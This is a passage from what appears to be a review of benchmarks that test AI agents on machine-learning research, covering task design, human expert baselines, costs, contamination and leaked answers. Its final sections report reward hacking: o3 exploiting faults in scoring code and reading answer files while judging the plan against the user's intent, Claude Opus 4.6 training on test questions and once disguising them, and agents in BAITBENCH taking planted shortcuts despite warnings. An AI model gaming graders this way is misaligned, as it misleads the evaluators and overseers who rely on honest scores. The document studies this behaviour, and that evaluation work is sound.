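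The 14 agents used older or smaller models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. Each had 24 hours and one GPU per run. Only 59.3 percent of runs produced a valid submission, but on four tasks at least one run beat the published record.

| Task | Published record | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | One fine-tuned language model: 90.5% | Two fine-tuned models, combined by a third: 93.1% |
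| Rate how similar two sentences are | One fine-tuned model with a new training objective: 0.85 | Weighted average of three models: 0.89 |
| Work out what a pronoun refers to | A fine-tuned model from 2020: 85% | A newer model, fine-tuned in the ordinary way: 88% |
| Forecast ride-share data (lower is better) | A general forecasting model not trained on this dataset: 1.185 | A small network trained on it: 1.153 |

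All four are competent uses of familiar methods, and the first two are ensembles of the kind that win Kaggle medals. Some of the records were also easier to beat than "state of the art" suggests. The forecasting paper tested how well a general model copes with unfamiliar data, so training a network on that data solves an easier problem. A published record is a demanding target only if other researchers have tried hard to beat it under the same conditions.

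### Hiding the method: ResearchGym

ResearchGym combines a recent, strong baseline with a known better answer. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. They used GPT-5 to extract facts about each paper, such as whether its code was public and how much computing power it needed, and to filter the list to 90. They then selected five of these by hand.

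The starter repository for each task holds the data, the earlier methods and the evaluation code, but not the paper's own method. To check that nothing else essential was missing, the researchers put that method back and confirmed that it came close to its published scores. A written description gives the agent the research goal and a results table with a blank row for its own method. The agent can run the grading script, which uses the paper's original evaluation, at any time. The five tasks have 39 sub-tasks, typically different datasets or settings, and the agent is told which to tackle first. The agent can search the web, but the benchmark blocks 160 addresses related to the papers.

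Removing a method without leaving clues is difficult, because traces remain in settings files, file names and shared code. One of the papers, on learning new classes of image without forgetting old ones, proposed a variant of LoRA, a technique that adapts a large network by training a small number of added weights. The researchers left standard LoRA in the repository because the baselines used it. In more than 20 runs on that task, every method the agents proposed combined LoRA with a penalty for changing important weights. The starting code may have steered them towards one family of ideas.

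The main agent used GPT-5 and attempted each task three times. It beat the strongest baseline in one of its 15 runs and completed an average of 26.5 percent of the sub-tasks. The table shows its best result on each main sub-task.

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Best of three runs | Paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn new image classes | Accuracy | 86.75 | 80.42 | 88.01 |
| Split materials-science text into units | F1 | 83.50 | 42.25 | 84.90 |
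| Match images with text | Image-to-text recall | 60.65 | 58.95 | 63.35 |
| | Text-to-image recall | 69.90 | 70.00 | 70.30 |
| Explain predictions about time series | CPD (A) | 0.448 | 0.589 | 0.463 |
| | CPD (Z) | 0.573 | 0.525 | 0.602 |
| Reuse past experience in reinforcement learning | Average return | 3,395 | 1,407 | 4,102 |

The one success came in the time-series task, where the aim is to identify which data points led a model to its prediction. The agent found a different method from the paper's and beat it by 7 percent on the benchmark's combined score. That score averages two versions of the same measure. The agent did far better than the paper on one version, but worse than the baseline it had been given on the other. Whether it improved on the paper therefore depends on whether the two versions deserve equal weight.

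GPT-5.4 agents nearly always beat FML-bench's baselines at least once in three attempts, while the GPT-5 agent beat ResearchGym's baseline on one of five tasks. The FML-bench agents used a newer model and ran more experiments, which explains some of the gap, but ResearchGym's baselines are also much closer to the best known results. In the image-class task, the paper's own method gained only 1.3 points over the baseline, so an agent can reach 98 percent of the paper's score and still do worse than the starting code.

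### Were the agents short of ideas?

Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the hidden method to find out whether it lacked a good idea or failed to carry one out. The text-splitting score rose from 42.25 to 75.7, still well below the baseline. Accuracy on the image-class task did not improve. In the reinforcement learning task, the agent understood the idea of training a generator of artificial experience, but its generator never produced any data. There was only one hinted run per task, but the results suggest a weakness in implementation, as the MLRC-Bench experiments did.

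Agents also usually stopped making progress after about nine hours, and another 12 hours and $10 in model fees did not improve their results. They often failed to notice that an experiment had stopped. In one run, Claude Code checked a log file at least six times over about eight hours and found it unchanged each time. It noted that the file was stuck but guessed that the output was delayed, and it kept waiting for a training run that had already crashed.

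The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.5, run in Claude Code, and GPT-5.2-Codex, run in Codex. Codex completed 62.6 percent of the sub-tasks and Claude Code 43.2 percent, both well above the GPT-5 agent, but neither matched a paper's own result on any main sub-task. Several generations of models have followed, and the progress on CORE-Bench suggests that practical failures like these can disappear quickly. Any new test would also need newer papers, since the original five may now be in the models' training data.

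### Which papers become tasks?

ResearchGym kept about one in every 277 papers. Its filters are unusually well documented, so they show which kinds of research this method of making tasks excludes.

| Requirement | Research it excludes | Example of a rejected paper |
|---|---|---|
| A result that a program can score | Theory, proofs, surveys and analysis | None given |
| Public code and data | Unpublished work, and studies of restricted data | 3D object detection, with over 300 gigabytes of restricted data |
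| At most 24 gigabytes of GPU memory | Most work on large models | Keeping language models faithful to retrieved documents |
| Experiments that finish within 12 to 24 hours | Long training runs | Recognising images unlike the training data |
| Scores that don't depend on the hardware | Making models faster or cheaper to run | Adapting models on a small portable computer |

The memory limit matters most for judging whether AI can automate AI research. The paper on retrieved documents needed language models with about seven billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards, and even these were too large for the limit. Compressing them to fit would have changed the baseline scores. A benchmark with this limit can't include most experiments on the kind of model it tests.

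Excluding analysis leaves out papers that explain why a method succeeds or what a model has learned. These papers may have no score to improve, but an agent can still reproduce their findings. PaperBench includes a study of how a common training method makes a language model less toxic, because its graders can check whether the agent found the same mechanism. Reproduction can therefore cover kinds of research that the other two designs can't, but it gives the agent the question and the method.

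Moukpe and colleagues began with about 380 papers and gave their checkers 15 to 20 minutes to install each paper's code and find its data. They wanted the messiness of real research code, but this check removed the messiest projects. DeltaML-Bench and AIRS-Bench both took their candidates from Papers With Code, a site that ranked published results on standard datasets, so they favour problems that already have a dataset and an agreed metric. Lupidi and colleagues prepared about 100 tasks, then cut them to 20 to keep the benchmark manageable and accurate.

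Researchers abandon many projects because the idea doesn't work, and those projects rarely become papers, let alone award-winning ones. A task made from a successful paper therefore gives an agent a problem that somebody has already solved and found worth solving. In ordinary research, researchers also have to decide whether to give up. An agent that never gave up could do well on these tasks but waste months of computing time on a real project.

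## What do tasks built by hand with human experts add?

Published papers report how good a result was, but seldom how many hours the researchers spent on it or how often they failed first. Benchmark designers can measure both by writing new problems and paying experts to work on them under the same limits as the agents. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, did this for RE-Bench, released in November 2024.

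RE-Bench has seven "environments", each consisting of a problem, a computer, working starter code and a scoring rule.

| Environment | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Optimise LLM Foundry | Make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing its behaviour |
| Optimise a kernel | Write GPU code that computes running totals as fast as possible |
| Fix embedding | Restore a language model whose table for converting words into numbers has had its entries scrambled |
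| Scaling law experiment | Predict the best settings for a large training run from small ones |
| Restricted architecture | Train a model to fill in missing words without using division or exponentiation |
| Fine-tune GPT-2 | Turn GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a question-answering chatbot |
| Rust scaffolding | Write prompts and software that help GPT-3.5 solve contest problems in the programming language Rust |

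The starter code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, so an agent that gets halfway between them scores 0.5, and one that beats the reference scores more than 1.

### Speeding up a GPU kernel

In the kernel environment, the agent must apply a function to a long list of numbers and return the running totals. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, the running totals are 3, 4, 8, 9, 14, 23. An ordinary processor can compute them one after another, but this is harder to do quickly on a GPU, which is fast only when it does thousands of small calculations at once, because each total depends on the one before.

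The usual solution is to split the list into blocks, so that the GPU can compute the running totals of all the blocks at the same time. The blocks 3, 1, 4 and 1, 5, 9 have running totals of 3, 4, 8 and 1, 6, 15. The GPU then adds 8, the last total of the first block, to each total in the second, which gives 9, 14, 23. Moving numbers in and out of memory takes longer than adding them, so a good kernel also reads each number as few times as possible.

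The score uses the logarithm of the running time, so halving the time always earns the same number of points. If the starter code took 8 milliseconds and the reference solution 2, a kernel that took 4 would score 0.5. In METR's first tests, an agent using OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a kernel that ran in 0.64 milliseconds. The fastest kernel from the nine experts who tried the task took 0.67.

### Predicting a large training run from small ones

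Testing many settings on a full-size language model takes too much compute, so developers run small experiments and extrapolate. In the scaling-law environment, the agent must decide how large a network to use, and how long to train it, for a run of 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Each of its experiments may use at most 10¹⁶ operations, one-fiftieth of that number.

Training a network with N parameters on D tokens (pieces of text) takes roughly 6ND operations. With a fixed number of operations, a network twice as large can train on only half as much text. The network needs to be small enough to train on sufficient text but large enough to make full use of it.

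A sensible approach is to train networks of several sizes at each of a few small compute budgets and note which size gives the lowest loss, a measure of prediction error. If the best size grows in proportion to Cᵃ, where C is the budget, the agent can estimate a from these results. With a = 0.5, the best network for the large run is about 7.1 times as large as the best one for 10¹⁶ operations. With a = 0.6, it is about 10.5 times as large, so an agent that estimated 0.6 when the true value was 0.5 would choose a network almost 50 percent too large.

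An agent working on the kernel can time each version within seconds, but in this task it can't check its answer, because that would take a run of the forbidden size. The agent has to judge how far to trust its own measurements, as researchers do before they commit to an expensive experiment.

### Experts and agents on the same clock

METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The experts measurably improved the starter code in 82 percent of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24 percent. METR compared these results with those of agents using o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

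With two hours in total for each environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents took an early lead because they could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person. According to the *RE-Bench* entry in CodeSOTA, an online catalogue of benchmarks, the models of late 2024 levelled off after about two hours, while experts kept improving.

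The comparison also depends on how each side divided its time. METR counted total hours and took the best of several attempts, so an agent's eight hours could be one long attempt or sixteen half-hour ones. Repeated short attempts help an agent that is fast but erratic. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of producing a strong solution, sixteen independent attempts have an 81 percent chance of producing at least one.

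The experts' 32-hour result is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. This probably understates what people can do in that time, because someone who worked on one problem for 32 hours would start the second day knowing what had failed on the first. The two-hour result is also biased against the experts, because it uses their scores two hours into an eight-hour attempt, when many were still reading the code. Someone with only two hours would have aimed for a quick improvement.

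Taking the best attempt is reasonable when a company can run many agents and has a reliable score for choosing among their solutions. Without such a score, someone has to read sixteen solutions and judge which is best, and METR did not count that time.

### What has changed since 2024

CodeSOTA's RE-Bench entry lists no scores for newer models, and METR found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes gamed the graders, so raw scores need checking. METR also combined RE-Bench with a larger set of software tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Automating AI Research*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the horizon rose from about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Most of the underlying tasks are software engineering, but such a large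 rise makes it unlikely that experts would still be ahead at eight hours.

In one of Anthropic's own tests, which is much like the first RE-Bench environment, the model must speed up the training of a small language model on an ordinary processor. According to Clark, the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic expects a person to need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. That estimate covers only one level of speed-up, so we can't use it to work out how long a person would need to reach 52 times.

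### PostTrainBench: ten hours to train a small model

Newer benchmarks use tasks closer to current model development. Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a useful assistant through further training, called post-training. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents this job in *PostTrainBench*, released in March. Each agent had to improve one of four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on one of seven tests. It had ten hours on one H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, and could use the web, but it received no training data or starter code.

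In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Gemma model to write short Python functions. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent gathered about 203,000 examples and began training, but the command timed out after almost six hours with training only 38 percent complete. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again, which raised accuracy to 28.7 percent. A final round with 30,000 examples raised it to 37.3 percent. The run cost $4.62 in model fees.

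For the human comparison, Rank and colleagues used the official "instruct" versions of the same four models, which their developers had post-trained. The table gives average scores across the four models. The "examples in prompt" column gives the base models' scores with no further training and a few solved examples in the prompt.

| Test | Base model | Examples in prompt | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official version |
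|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Writing code | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

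Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average of any agent and closed 36 percent of the gap between the base models and the official ones. But its lead over untrained models given examples in the prompt comes entirely from function calling. On the other six tests together, those untrained models did slightly better. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and a little training fixes that. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach about 30 percent fairly easily and to find further progress much harder.

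Each side has an advantage in the comparison with official models. Developers used thousands of GPU-hours and the agent had ten GPU-hours, but the developers wanted a model that could do many things, while the agent had to improve only one score. One agent raised a Gemma model to 89 percent on function calling, compared with 67 percent for Google's version. This shows that an agent can beat experts on a narrow target they were not concentrating on, but not that it could produce a better assistant.

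The agents chose conservative methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, and spent their effort on the data and settings. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, as a second stage. More time did not always help, as Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. Many agents quit long before the time limit.

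By April, the best systems had reached 25 to 28 percent, according to Clark. Several groups have since built scaffolds to raise scores on this benchmark, including one that organises the search for training data as a tree. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (November 2026) goes further and trains the agent's own model on generated practice tasks. Future gains may therefore partly reflect practice on tasks of this kind, much as later Kaggle scores reflected scaffolds designed for Kaggle.

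### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, not a purpose-built benchmark, but its history of human work is unusually complete. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a set of web text in the least time, using eight H100s. The model was originally a copy of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Everyone publishes their code, so each new record builds on the last.

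Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors to the NanoGPT contest set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to 4o4 AI's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*. Some of their ideas also worked at much larger scale. The contest produced Muon, an optimiser (the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training), which developers later used for large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

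METR (2026) counted four records credited to AI agents by April. One came from *Aster* (2026), a system that cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by using memory more efficiently and avoiding repeated calculations. Two earlier AI systems had cut the time by 0.9 and 1.3 percent. The average record in the contest's history cut it by about 4 percent, but the AI systems entered late, after people had found the easiest improvements.

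Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. The agent starts with the code for one record and tries to match the next. Its score is the fraction of the human speed-up that it recovers:

fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8, an agent that reached 9.5 would score 0.25. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 0.2. With pseudocode, a text description and a short paper explaining the next record, the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 0.46. Zhao and colleagues also had this agent build on its own code from one record to the next. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speed-up, 20 percent of the second and none of the third. Because it fell short early, it started later records from slower code than people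 had.

These models date from early 2025, and later agents have done far better on a version of the contest that focuses on optimisers. Entrants try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, and may change only the optimiser, its schedules, the network's starting weights and some other settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two weeks of work by two agents. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

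By August, the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect then tested 18 models without internet access, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The table gives selected results from its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which lists each model's best run.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of gap to human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
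| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 days | 26.8% |

After one day, Fable 5 had closed 41 percent of the gap, and it doubled that share over the following week. Agents from 2024 levelled off within hours. If Prime Intellect had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have missed most of the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5.

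None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the best solutions used techniques similar to published ones. Prime Intellect found that the stronger models chose better experiments, carried them out more carefully and interpreted noisy results better. This is evidence of research skill, even though the agents invented nothing comparable to Muon.

### FrontierML and the work of an AI laboratory

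In the speedrun, an agent can measure its progress exactly against the target loss. In FrontierML, which the start-up Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, the agent can't see the criteria for the final evaluation, so it must devise its own measure of progress and decide how far to trust it. The benchmark has 25 open problems in machine learning, including how to train a language model without backpropagation, the standard method of working out how each weight contributed to an error. An agent has 12 hours, H100 GPUs, and collections of papers and datasets.

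Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) tested five models on 25 problems. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with an average of 0.523 on a normalised scale, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the models reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any problem. Radar Digital gives no scores for people, so it is hard to tell whether a good researcher would normally reach this level in 12 hours or whether very few could.

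In December, Meta's research group FAIR and four universities released Mini-Frontier-Lab, a benchmark with an explicit human standard. Its 29 tasks follow the work of a language-model laboratory: six on pretraining, four on the stages between pretraining and reinforcement learning, nine on reinforcement learning, five on building agents, and five on alignment and serving the finished model to users. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* that agents reached the expert standard in only five of 464 attempts. Fable 5.2 did best, reaching it in 3.4 percent of its attempts. That figure could be one success in 29 attempts or two in 58, so it is too imprecise to rank the leading models.

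### What the human comparison costs

METR paid its experts an average of about $1,855 per eight-hour attempt, or roughly $130,000 for all 71 attempts. An agent's eight-hour run cost about $123 in model fees. The expense of paying experts is the main reason for having seven environments instead of 75. With seven, a gain of 0.7 on a single environment raises the average by 0.1. If an agent's true ability varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over seven has a standard error of about 0.19, which more runs of the same environments would not reduce.

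Computing adds to the cost, and realistic tasks need the most computing. Garikaparthi and colleagues list RE-Bench among the benchmarks that are difficult to reproduce because of their hardware demands. Running all 28 PostTrainBench tasks costs up to $840 in GPU time, and Rank and colleagues could afford three repetitions only for the leading agents. Prime Intellect's two weeks of speedruns in May used about 14,000 hours on H200s, a faster successor to the H100.

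OpenRSI Foundation's *OpenRSI Index*, a benchmark still in preview, includes tasks closer in size to real development projects. One task, on post-training a model with 122 billion parameters, requires 20,864 H100-hours per run. At the rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assumed, a single run would cost more than $50,000. Few groups outside large companies could repeat the run often enough to measure how much the results vary.

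### Who the agent is being compared with

METR found its experts through its professional contacts, its own hiring process and outreach to doctoral students. A group drawn only from leading AI companies would probably have scored higher and overtaken the agents sooner. With about ten attempts per environment, a few unusually strong or weak people could change the result. A claim that an agent "matches human experts" should therefore include how the designers recruited those experts and how many worked on each task.

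Experts' performance depends as much on familiarity with the problem as on general skill. METR's experts first saw their environment when their timed attempt began. An engineer who has maintained a company's training code for a year would not need to spend the first hour reading it, and would know which optimisations colleagues had already tried. RE-Bench therefore compares an agent with a capable newcomer, which helps a company decide whether to hire a contractor for a day. A company that wants to predict whether agents could replace its own researchers would need scores from people who already know the code.

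The speedrun has almost the opposite problem, because its human record combines two years of work by dozens of people, each starting from the best code so far. The record also keeps changing. Claude Opus 4.7 held the optimiser record in May with 2,930 steps, but the same result in August would have been 330 steps behind the human record. METR's human scores from 2024 are fixed, which makes it easier to compare agents from different years. But they come from people using the tools of 2024, and an expert given the same eight hours today would probably work with an agent.

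## How much do contamination, leaked answers and gaming distort the scores?

A comparison between agents and experts is fair only if both had to solve the problem. An agent can also score well because it already had a solution, or because it satisfied the grader without doing the task. Using MLE-bench's dog-breed competition as a hypothetical example, four different problems could inflate a score:

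- **Solutions in the training data:** the model learned a winner's published method before the test began.
- **Solutions found during the test:** the agent searches the web and copies that method.
- **Exposed test answers:** a file in the task folder gives away the breeds of the test dogs. Researchers call this fault label leakage.
- **Gaming:** the agent gets a high score without building a working classifier, for example by interfering with the grading program.

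Contamination covers both remembered and looked-up solutions, but they need different remedies. Cutting off internet access stops an agent from looking up a solution but doesn't affect what the model remembers.

### MLE-bench's tests for contamination

OpenAI's team had reason to worry about contamination, because Kaggle's data and many winning solutions are public. In an early experiment, GPT-4's base model was given the first few rows of data from Kaggle's beginner Titanic contest and reproduced several more. *MLE-bench* describes three checks on 2024 agents.

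One check compared GPT-4o's scores with its familiarity with each competition. Language models tend to give higher probabilities to text they saw in training. The team took each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are usually winners' explanations of their methods. For a text of n tokens, familiarity is the average probability that GPT-4o's base model gave to each token after reading the ones before it:

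familiarity = (1/n) × Σ p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

GPT-4o's scores showed no correlation with how well it knew each competition. If remembered solutions had been driving the results, it should have done better in the competitions it knew best. But famous competitions with many discussion posts may also be harder to win, which could hide a benefit from memory.

The team also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions by hand, removing Kaggle's name, the competition's name and any unnecessary text. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 8.5 percent of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4 percent with the rewritten ones. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the experiment could not rule out a true drop of about 2.4 points, more than a quarter of the original score. Only the descriptions changed, so the model might still have recognised some competitions from their data.

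The last check used Dolos, a plagiarism detector designed for students' programs, to compare the code of every medal-winning submission with the top 50 public notebooks for the same competition. Dolos ignores variable and function names, breaks each program into sequences of 23 code tokens, and calculates the share of these sequences that two programs have in common. The team planned to review any submission that scored above 60 percent, and none did. This check would catch code that an agent had copied from the web or memorised, but it would miss a borrowed idea, such as which pretrained network to start from.

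### Why the 2024 result may not hold for later models

The team wrote that its experiments "make no guarantees about future models". One reason for caution is that GPT-4o may have been too weak to use what it had memorized. With AIDE, it made a valid submission in only 55 percent of attempts. In the MLRC-Bench and ResearchGym experiments, agents often failed to implement good ideas that researchers gave them. An agent that submits a valid file every time, as some did by late 2026, is much better able to turn a memorized method into a medal.

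Later models have also had more opportunity to learn the solutions. *AutoMind* (2025) notes that most of MLE-bench's competitions date from before 2023, and several from 2018 or earlier. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports direct evidence of memorisation on that benchmark, which tests bug-fixing and, like MLE-bench, draws on public material: every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for certain tasks.

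Changing a familiar task is one way to measure how much a model relies on having seen it. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported tests of two recent models on 89 software tasks and on versions with altered requirements or starting code. On the altered versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 13.3 percentage points lower and Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 15.8 points lower. Some of the drop may be because the alterations made the tasks harder. Repeating OpenAI's rewriting experiment with a 2026 model, and disguising the data as well, would test MLE-bench more directly.

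Published checks on newer Kaggle agents have mostly looked for copying. *MLE-STAR* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare its agent's solutions with 25 discussion posts from seven competitions, and the model rated every solution sufficiently novel. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (September 2026) compared an agent's code with 1,350 human solutions to 30 MLE-bench competitions. It flagged a pair only if the two programs were more alike, on two measures, than 95 percent of pairs of independently written human solutions. None of the 924,750 pairs met this standard.

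That result doesn't rule out copying. The thresholds were set so that 5 percent of the human pairs exceed each one, even though nobody copied anything. If the agent's code never exceeded both, its style probably differs from that of the human notebooks in general, so a tool that compares code could miss a borrowed method.

Nobody therefore knows how many points contamination adds to current MLE-bench scores. *AgentGA* (2026) recommends reading Kaggle-based scores as a measure of how well a system performs with whatever public knowledge its model brings, not how well it solves each task from scratch. A company that only wants accurate predictions would not mind where the method came from, but the difference matters when someone uses the score as evidence that an agent can do research on unsolved problems.

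### Solutions found during the test

MLE-bench's rule against looking up other people's solutions does not by itself stop an agent with web access from finding them. Scale Labs measured the effect of leaked answers on agents that answer questions by searching the web. Accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percent when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmark datasets. Further experiments suggested that Hugging Face was not the only source of answers.

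Agents can sometimes find a solution in the task files, without going online. Poolside, which develops coding models, examined the four agent benchmarks it used in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). All four were vulnerable, either because reference solutions were on the web or because the task files included the project's version history, a record of changes that can contain the finished solution. Poolside removed the history and sent its corrections to the benchmarks' maintainers. It then reviewed its own runs, using a language model and human readers, and found no significant cheating.

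Blocking the web entirely is simpler, but it prevents an agent from reading the literature, which is a normal part of research. As a compromise, ResearchGym blocks only addresses related to its papers.

### Answers exposed by the task files

MLE-bench's maintainers list known faults in 11 of its 75 competitions. Some are minor, such as a missing column in an example file, but in four competitions the files contain enough leaked information to make a perfect or nearly perfect score easy. Those four involve recognising gestures, locating smartphones, outlining structures in kidney tissue and predicting whether requests for pizza succeed.

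The pizza contest uses posts from an online community where people ask strangers to buy them a pizza. Contestants predict which requests will succeed. One field in the data holds the giver's username, if known, so a name there shows that somebody bought the pizza. An agent can benefit from this without intending to cheat, because an ordinary classifier trained on all the fields will learn to rely on that one.

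Suppose an agent would score 60.0 percent without help by winning medals in 45 of the 75 competitions. If it also wins a medal in the pizza contest by using the username field, its score rises to 61.3 percent. On MLE-bench Lite, which has 22 competitions including the pizza contest, the extra medal adds 4.5 points. Leading agents often differ by only one or two medals, so a single leak can change their order.

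The four leaks together could add at most 5.3 points to the full score. In February 2026, Disarray, one of the agents marked for leakage on the leaderboard, led the best unmarked agents by about three times that much. Most of its lead must therefore have come from something else, such as unlisted leaks or its combination of several models.

The maintainers say the pizza contest should be dropped, but they have postponed all corrections until a second version of the benchmark because changing the tasks now would invalidate existing leaderboard scores. Until then, they mark an entry for leakage only if its developers report that their agent used exposed answers. If the developers don't notice that a classifier relied on the username field, the entry goes unmarked.

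### Gaming the grader

Exposed answers can help an honest agent by accident. In gaming, also called reward hacking, the agent pursues the score by a route that the task's designers did not intend. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 gaming tasks by exploiting faults in the scoring code or getting access to answers meant only for checking its work. This happened in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, METR's large set of software tasks, and was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies about 30 percent of runs. In one RE-Bench environment, o3 eventually did it in every run.

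METR suggested that agents gamed RE-Bench more because they could read the whole scoring function, although its tasks were also harder and used different scaffolds. METR paid human experts more for higher scores, yet it knew of only one case in which a person gamed a task as the models did.

o3 did not simply misunderstand the task, since it answered "no" all ten times METR showed it one of its own plans for gaming a task and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention. Instructions also made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), repeats METR's finding that o3 planned to game one task in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt and in 95 percent when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer likely intended. With 20 runs per prompt, the difference is three runs and could easily be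 chance.

METR removes successful gaming from the capability scores it reports. PostTrainBench replaces the result of any run that breaks the rules with the untrained model's score. When Rank and colleagues had a language model audit newly tested agents in early 2026, it raised 23 flags across five of them, mostly because the agents had trained on test questions. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent, received 12 of the flags in 84 runs, and in one case it had disguised the copied questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. The penalty prevents agents from gaining by cheating, but it probably lowers Opus 4.6's average below what honest attempts at the same tasks would have scored.

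Some violations looked like mistakes. The dataset for the function-calling test has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on it in runs with three of the four base models. The same agent produced the 89 percent score on function calling that beat Google's own version of the Gemma model. Trust in that result therefore depends on whether the audit caught every run that used the test questions.

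An experiment from August 2026 measured how often agents take a shortcut when a legitimate solution is also available. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, made three artificial prediction tasks with a planted fault in the data. In one of them, records from the same source, such as a single user, appear in both the training data and the public test. The value to predict is

y = pattern in the features + source's own offset + noise

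An agent can learn the pattern honestly, but the features contain no information about the offset. It can estimate the offset by looking up other records from the same source, and so get a much better public score. This method fails on a hidden test in which every source is new. MLE-bench has a similar fault in its speech-recognition contest, where the same speakers can appear in both the training and test data.

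Prasad and colleagues planted a shortcut in every task they gave to seven agents, and judges classified 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 60.2 percent when the prompt only asked for a good score and 54.0 percent when it explicitly warned against such shortcuts. The lower figure is stronger evidence of cheating, because a Kaggle contestant told only to maximise a score might consider the shortcut fair to use. Because the shortcuts were planted, neither figure estimates how often agents cheat on ordinary benchmarks. The shortcuts did affect scores, however. In the two tasks that involved predicting a number, the typical error grew by about 1.0 between the public and hidden tests in the flagged runs, compared with 0.01 in the others.

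### What each defence costs

No single defence deals with all four problems, and every defence makes a benchmark harder to repeat, harder for outsiders to check or quicker to go out of date.

| Defence | What it helps prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Papers or contests newer than the model | Remembered solutions | Short shelf life, because the next model may have seen them |
| Unpublished questions | Remembered and looked-up solutions | Outsiders can't check the answer, and publication ends the protection |
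| Private tasks | Remembered and looked-up solutions | Outsiders can't repeat the test or look for faults |
| Live competitions | Remembered solutions and answers in public files | Nobody can repeat the contest under the same conditions |
| Newly written tasks | Remembered solutions, at first | Writing them is expensive, and solutions spread once the tasks are public |
| Inspection of run logs | Gaming and looked-up solutions | Reviewers make mistakes, and outsiders need access to the logs |

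*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tests ten open models on four Kaggle contests that are newer than the models' pretraining data. The earliest contest is from late October 2025, and agents had no internet access. Running the whole suite costs about $10, but it covers only small tables of data, with at most 20 minutes per run. The dates also don't rule out contamination. MiniMax-M2.1, which ranked first, was released in December 2025, and its stated June cutoff applies only to pretraining, so later stages of training could have included newer material.

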